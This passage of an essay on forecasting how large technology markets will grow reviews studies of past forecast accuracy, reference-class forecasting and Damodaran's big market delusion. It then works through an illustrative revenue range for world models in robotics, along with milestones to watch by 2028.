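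In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, found its results hard to learn from, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without giving a level of accuracy. Forecasters also rarely wrote down how confident they were, and in most cases nobody recorded what a simple extrapolation would have predicted at the time. The success rates are therefore rough, but these faults are easy to look for in a new forecast.

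Only one of these researchers, Funk (2017), measured sales, in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. The editors of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* publish lists of ten technologies that they expect to have a profound impact on the economy. Funk looked up the later sales, mostly for 2015, of the 40 technologies on the lists for 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, and found usable figures for 33. Four had annual sales above $10 billion, eight had between $1 billion and $10 billion, and 21 had less than $1 billion, including 14 with less than $100 million. Eight technologies that the editors had never chosen passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

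Funk picked the eight missed technologies with hindsight and took the sales figures largely from summaries of commercial market reports. Funk also judged at least one technology too early. Natural language processing, which was on the 2001 list, looked like a modest success after fourteen years, with sales of $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's count. By 2026 it was one of the best picks on the list, because the field had produced large language models, whose two leading sellers passed $100 billion in annualized revenue that year.

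### Railways, roads and the outside view

Forecast errors that mostly run in one direction suggest a cause other than bad luck. The best evidence comes from transport. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) compared forecast traffic with actual traffic in the first year of operation for 210 projects in 14 countries, worth $59 billion in total.

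For half of the 183 road projects, actual traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 percent, but the forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high. Planners overestimated passenger numbers for nine out of ten railways, by 106 percent on average, so trains carried about half the expected passengers. Including two unusual German projects lowers that average to 65 percent. Forecasts didn't improve over the 30 years of data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that uncertainty alone would produce errors in both directions, as it did for roads, and that railway promoters may have learned that high forecasts get projects approved.

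The old technology forecasts resemble the road forecasts, since they were too early as often as too late. But most of the documents Mullins used came from governments and international bodies such as the United Nations. The people who made the largest world-model forecasts are in a position closer to a railway promoter's, because they benefit if others believe the number.

Flyvbjerg's remedy is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases whose results show what to expect of a new one. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says this gives planners an "outside view" of their own project. They collect comparable finished projects, record how these turned out, and decide where among them the new project belongs. Few people do this voluntarily. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) reports that none of several hundred transport forecasts had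 used the method, although it helps most with projects of a kind the organisation has never attempted.

The planner then pulls the original estimate towards the average of the class, and pulls harder if such estimates have been unreliable. Suppose a start-up expects revenue of $1 billion in ten years, similar companies averaged $200 million, and past forecasts of this kind deserve a weight of 0.3:

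$200 million + 0.3 × ($1 billion − $200 million) = $440 million

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that reference-class forecasting can miss extreme outcomes without precedent, though only in very few cases. Those cases matter more in technology markets, where a single product such as the smartphone can earn more than all the others in its class. A reference class best shows what usually happens, so a forecaster who expects an exception should explain why this case differs.

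Funk's 33 technologies are a reasonable reference class for world models because editors chose them while they were promising but unproven. Only 12 percent passed $10 billion in sales within ten to fourteen years. World models probably have much more investment than most of the 33 did, which is a reason to expect better than average results, but investment alone doesn't produce sales.

### When each plan is plausible but the total is not

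Damodaran (2013), in *When the pieces add up to too much*, uses frozen yogurt shops to illustrate the next problem. When his children suggested opening one, there was only one shop within five miles of his home. A few years later there were 25. Each owner had spotted a real gap in the market, but there weren't enough yogurt eaters for all of them.

Damodaran looked for the same mistake in the share prices of companies that sold online advertising. In October 2013 investors valued Google's business, excluding its cash, at about $241 billion. If they required a return of 10 percent a year and Google's profit margin stayed the same, its revenue would have to rise from $57 billion to $168 billion by 2023 to justify the price. The same calculation for the other companies gave total online advertising revenue of $319 billion, about 5 percent more than the $303 billion he estimated for the whole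 market on optimistic assumptions. A reader objected that LinkedIn earned most of its money from recruiters and that most of Yahoo's value came from its stakes in other companies. Damodaran accepted both points, which could have been enough to remove the 5 percent excess.

He repeated the exercise in August 2015 and found a larger gap. Damodaran (2019), in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion*, reports that the companies' share prices implied revenue of $523 billion in 2025, but he expected the market to reach only $466 billion. Facebook's share price alone implied $129 billion. Cornell and Damodaran (2020), in *The Big Market Delusion*, present this as a general pattern. A big market attracts overconfident founders and investors, who price each company as a likely winner until it becomes clear that the companies must share the growth.

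Cannabis fits the pattern well. In October 2018 the ten largest listed cannabis companies were worth more than $48 billion, over 20 times their combined revenue, and within about a year cannabis shares had lost more than half their value. Online advertising fits it badly, because the market was easily large enough for all the companies in the 2015 calculation. WPP Media put worldwide advertising revenue at $1.14 trillion for 2025 and expected 73.2 percent of it, about $834 billion, to go to purely digital advertising. Facebook's owner, Meta, had revenue of $201 billion that year, far more than the improbable $129 billion it had seemed to need.

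Most of the error came from assuming that online advertising would take half of all advertising spending, when it took nearly three quarters. WPP Media may also define advertising more broadly than Damodaran's source did. Damodaran had made a similar mistake in 2014, when he treated the existing taxi business as Uber's market. Adding up the rivals' revenues shows what market size investors are assuming, but someone still has to judge whether that size is realistic.

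Damodaran's *Trillion Dollar Market Caps* applied the idea to AI in November 2025. Investors were valuing the makers of large language models at a total of $1.5 trillion or more, on combined revenue of less than $100 billion. Eight months later, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, so that revenue figure was soon out of date. Damodaran also calculated that Tesla would need more than $2.2 trillion in annual revenue to justify its share price at its current profit margin. He thought this stretched the limits of the possible, even with robots and self-driving included. Higher margins on robots would reduce the revenue Tesla needs.

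### Seven questions

1. What does the figure count? Vendor revenue, a total addressable market and economic value can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same product. Nvidia's $50 trillion, which probably counts all the sales of physical industries, fails here.

2. Who pays for the product today, and how much? In 2014 Uber's supporters could point to actual spending in San Francisco. Payments from a company's own investors, or from a firm run by the same people, count for less than those from an unconnected customer.

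3. Which steps lead from the size of the industry to the sellers' revenue? Each step should be a number that somebody can measure, such as the share of warehouses that renew a subscription. PitchBook's table gives no steps between the games industry's revenue and the revenue of companies selling world models.

4. What had comparable technologies earned at the same age? The forecaster should choose the class before looking up the results, and should include the failures.

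5. Do the revenues that rival companies need add up to more than the market? If they do, either some of the companies will disappoint their investors or the estimate of the market is too low.

6. What does the forecaster sell? An interest is not proof of error. Intel paid for Lanctot's forecast of a $7 trillion passenger economy, and Lanctot was still more cautious about dates than the companies building the cars. But a forecast deserves more trust if its author would suffer for being too optimistic. Nvidia's executives answer to shareholders for the revenue they predict for next quarter, and to nobody for the $50 trillion.

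7. What result within the next two years would count against the forecast? Nobody can check a figure for 2050 until then, but it implies something about 2028. The forecaster should say what that is.

Sceptics should answer the same questions. An analyst who expects world models to remain a small business also assumes a price and a number of customers. The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones was wrong mainly because of one such assumption.

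### An illustrative range for robotics

The third question is easiest to understand with numbers. The following calculation estimates what sellers of world models might earn from robots and other physical machines in 2035. It is illustrative, because the ranges are judgements. It starts from the $50 trillion that Huang gave for the physical economy, as Lichtenberg reported, and narrows it in five steps:

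revenue = $50 trillion × labour share × share automated × price relative to wages × software's share × world models' share

The labour share is the part of those industries' sales that goes to wages. The share automated is the part of that work that machines do by 2035. The price is what customers pay for machines per dollar of wages replaced. Software's share is what remains of that payment after hardware, installation and repairs, and part of it goes to world models.

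| Input | Low | High | Revenue with only this input low | Revenue with only this input high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 20% | 35% | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| Share automated | 1% | 30% | $3 billion | $81 billion |
| Price relative to wages | 30% | 70% | $10 billion | $23 billion |
| Software's share | 10% | 40% | $7 billion | $30 billion |
| World models' share of software | 10% | 50% | $7 billion | $33 billion |

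The revenue is $0.3 billion with every input at its low end and $735 billion with every input at its high end. Neither extreme is likely. If the inputs are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of falling below its low end, all five would do so together about once in 3.2 million cases.

A more useful range treats each pair of numbers as a 90 percent interval with a lognormal shape, meaning that the true value is as likely to be more than double the middle as less than half of it. The middle of each range is then the square root of low times high, which gives:

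$50 trillion × 26.5% × 5.5% × 45.8% × 20% × 22.4% ≈ $15 billion

The width of the combined range is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of high divided by low for each of the five inputs, squaring the results, adding them, and taking the square root, which gives 4.14. Half of that, 2.07, lies on each side of the middle outcome of $15 billion. Since e^2.07 is about 7.9, the 90 percent range runs from $15 billion / 7.9 to $15 billion × 7.9, or roughly $2 billion to $120 billion. The average outcome is about $33 billion, more than twice the middle one, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. An investor who can afford many failures might reasonably care more about the average.

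Measured by those squares, the share automated accounts for about two thirds of the spread and the labour share for less than 2 percent. Better evidence about which jobs robots will do, and when, would therefore narrow the forecast far more than more careful research on wages.

Estimates by economists and banks can replace four of the five inputs, at least roughly.

| Input | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
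| Labour share | 18% | Value added of about a third of sales, and the 53 percent labour share in Acemoglu's estimate |
| Share automated | 4.6% | Acemoglu's estimate for all AI in the United States over ten years |
| Price relative to wages | 47% | The $23,500 robot implied by Morgan Stanley's forecast, spread over five years, and Jonas's average pay of $10,000 |
| Software's share | 25% | RBC's $3 trillion for software beside $9 trillion for robots |
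| World models' share of software | 10–50% | No outside figure |

These inputs give a range of $5 billion to $24 billion, with a middle estimate of $11 billion. This range is misleadingly narrow because it treats 4.6 percent as certain. Acemoglu was estimating something else, and evidence since then suggests that AI adoption is higher than his figure. Restoring the original 1 to 30 percent while keeping the other borrowed figures gives a range of $2 billion to $85 billion, with a middle estimate of $13 billion, so the borrowed figures change the answer surprisingly little.

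The middle estimate may still be too high for 2035. At Jonas's average pay, $50 trillion of sales with a 26.5 percent labour share would support about 1.3 billion workers, so 5.5 percent automation means machines doing the work of more than 70 million people. Morgan Stanley expects 13 million humanoids in use that year, which would replace about 1 percent of those workers if each replaced one. Driverless trucks and ordinary robot arms would have to replace the others. Funk's class suggests that most promising technologies don't get near $15 billion in that time.

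The inputs may not be independent, either. If robots improve mainly because world models work, the share of work automated and the share of software money that goes to world models would rise together. If the two were perfectly correlated, the range would widen to between $1 billion and $210 billion. Competition could narrow the range, since lower robot prices would persuade more companies to use them.

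A forecast in the trillions is defensible if it assumes that machines will do nearly all physical work by a certain year, and the argument should then be about that share and that year. If machines did 90 percent of the work and the other inputs kept their middle values, customers would pay about $5.5 trillion a year for physical AI, of which sellers of world models would get about $240 billion. With the other inputs at their high ends, world models alone would bring in $2.2 trillion a year. The formula is least reliable at this level of automation, because wages and prices would probably be very different. These figures are revenue rather than profit, and Nordhaus found that innovators have on average kept only about 2 percent of the value of their inventions as profit.

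With a range for the market, it is possible to ask the fifth question, about rivals. AMD agreed to pay $8.2 billion for World Labs, and investors valued AMI Labs at about $4.5 billion and Odyssey at $1.45 billion. That is about $14 billion together. If the owners want a return of 15 percent a year, the three businesses must be worth about $50 billion in 2035. A simplified version of Damodaran's break-even calculation values a mature company at

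revenue × profit margin × share of profit paid out / (required return − growth)

A company with a 20 percent margin that pays out 80 percent of its profit and grows 4 percent a year is worth 3.2 times its revenue at a required return of 9 percent. The three would then need about $16 billion in annual revenue to justify their prices, and more if they have to sell new shares before they reach it. That would take up the whole middle estimate for robotics, leaving nothing for Nvidia, Google or the robot makers that are building their own models. Their prices could still be reasonable, since all three could also earn money from games and film, and AMD can profit from World Labs through chip sales. But investors in all three are counting on success outside robotics, a market above the middle of the range, or the failure of most other sellers.

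### Results to watch by the end of 2028

In robotics, revenue is the simplest measure. Sales of world models to makers of robots and vehicles would reach the middle estimate of $15 billion in 2035 if they were about $120 million in 2028 and doubled every year after that. If all sellers together earn less than $120 million in 2028, sales would have to more than double each year on average to reach the estimate, and a forecaster should lower it.

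Low sales could also mean that robot makers are using free models such as Cosmos, so it helps to track what the robots are used for. Manufacturing and logistics took only 18 percent of humanoid installations in the first half of 2026. If that share passes half by the end of 2028, and factories that bought ten robots go on to order a hundred, the share of work automated will probably end up in the upper part of its range. If most humanoids are still used for dancing, guiding tours or recording training data, it will probably end up in the lower part. A robot maker could settle a separate doubt by publishing a test in which a robot trained with a world model outperforms one trained on extra real recordings that cost the same.

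In games, the price of an hour of play is easy to follow. If Google's price for Genie 4, $363 an hour, fell tenfold by the end of 2028, it would still have to fall another 24-fold by 2030, the year of PitchBook's forecast, to match what an hour on a PC or console is worth. A better sign than a falling price would be a game that generates its world while people play and still has paying players a year after its release. If studios use world models only to build ordinary games, that would be evidence for the smaller market in production tools.

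Two years is too short to prove much in health care. A trial large enough to detect a modest fall in surgical complications needs thousands of operations, and regulators would review the results after that. But by the end of 2028, a serious company should have registered a randomized trial of a product that predicts how an individual patient will respond to a treatment. It should also have named a hospital or supplier, unconnected with its management, that is paying for the product. An insurer's decision to pay separately for such a product would be stronger evidence than FDA clearance. If AMI Labs and Nabla have only announced further partnerships by then, they will not yet have shown that their market exists.

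In education, a forecast should rest on a randomized trial that compares a simulated lesson with a good ordinary lesson on the same topic, tests the pupils without the software, and reports how long they used it. Usage should be checked first, because high scores among the keenest pupils won't support a forecast if only a few pupils use the simulations as intended. A school district that renews its licence from its ordinary budget after a grant or free trial ends would be better evidence of demand than pilot projects. The yearly computing cost per pupil also has to fall below that of Tennessee's tutoring program, which was about $15.
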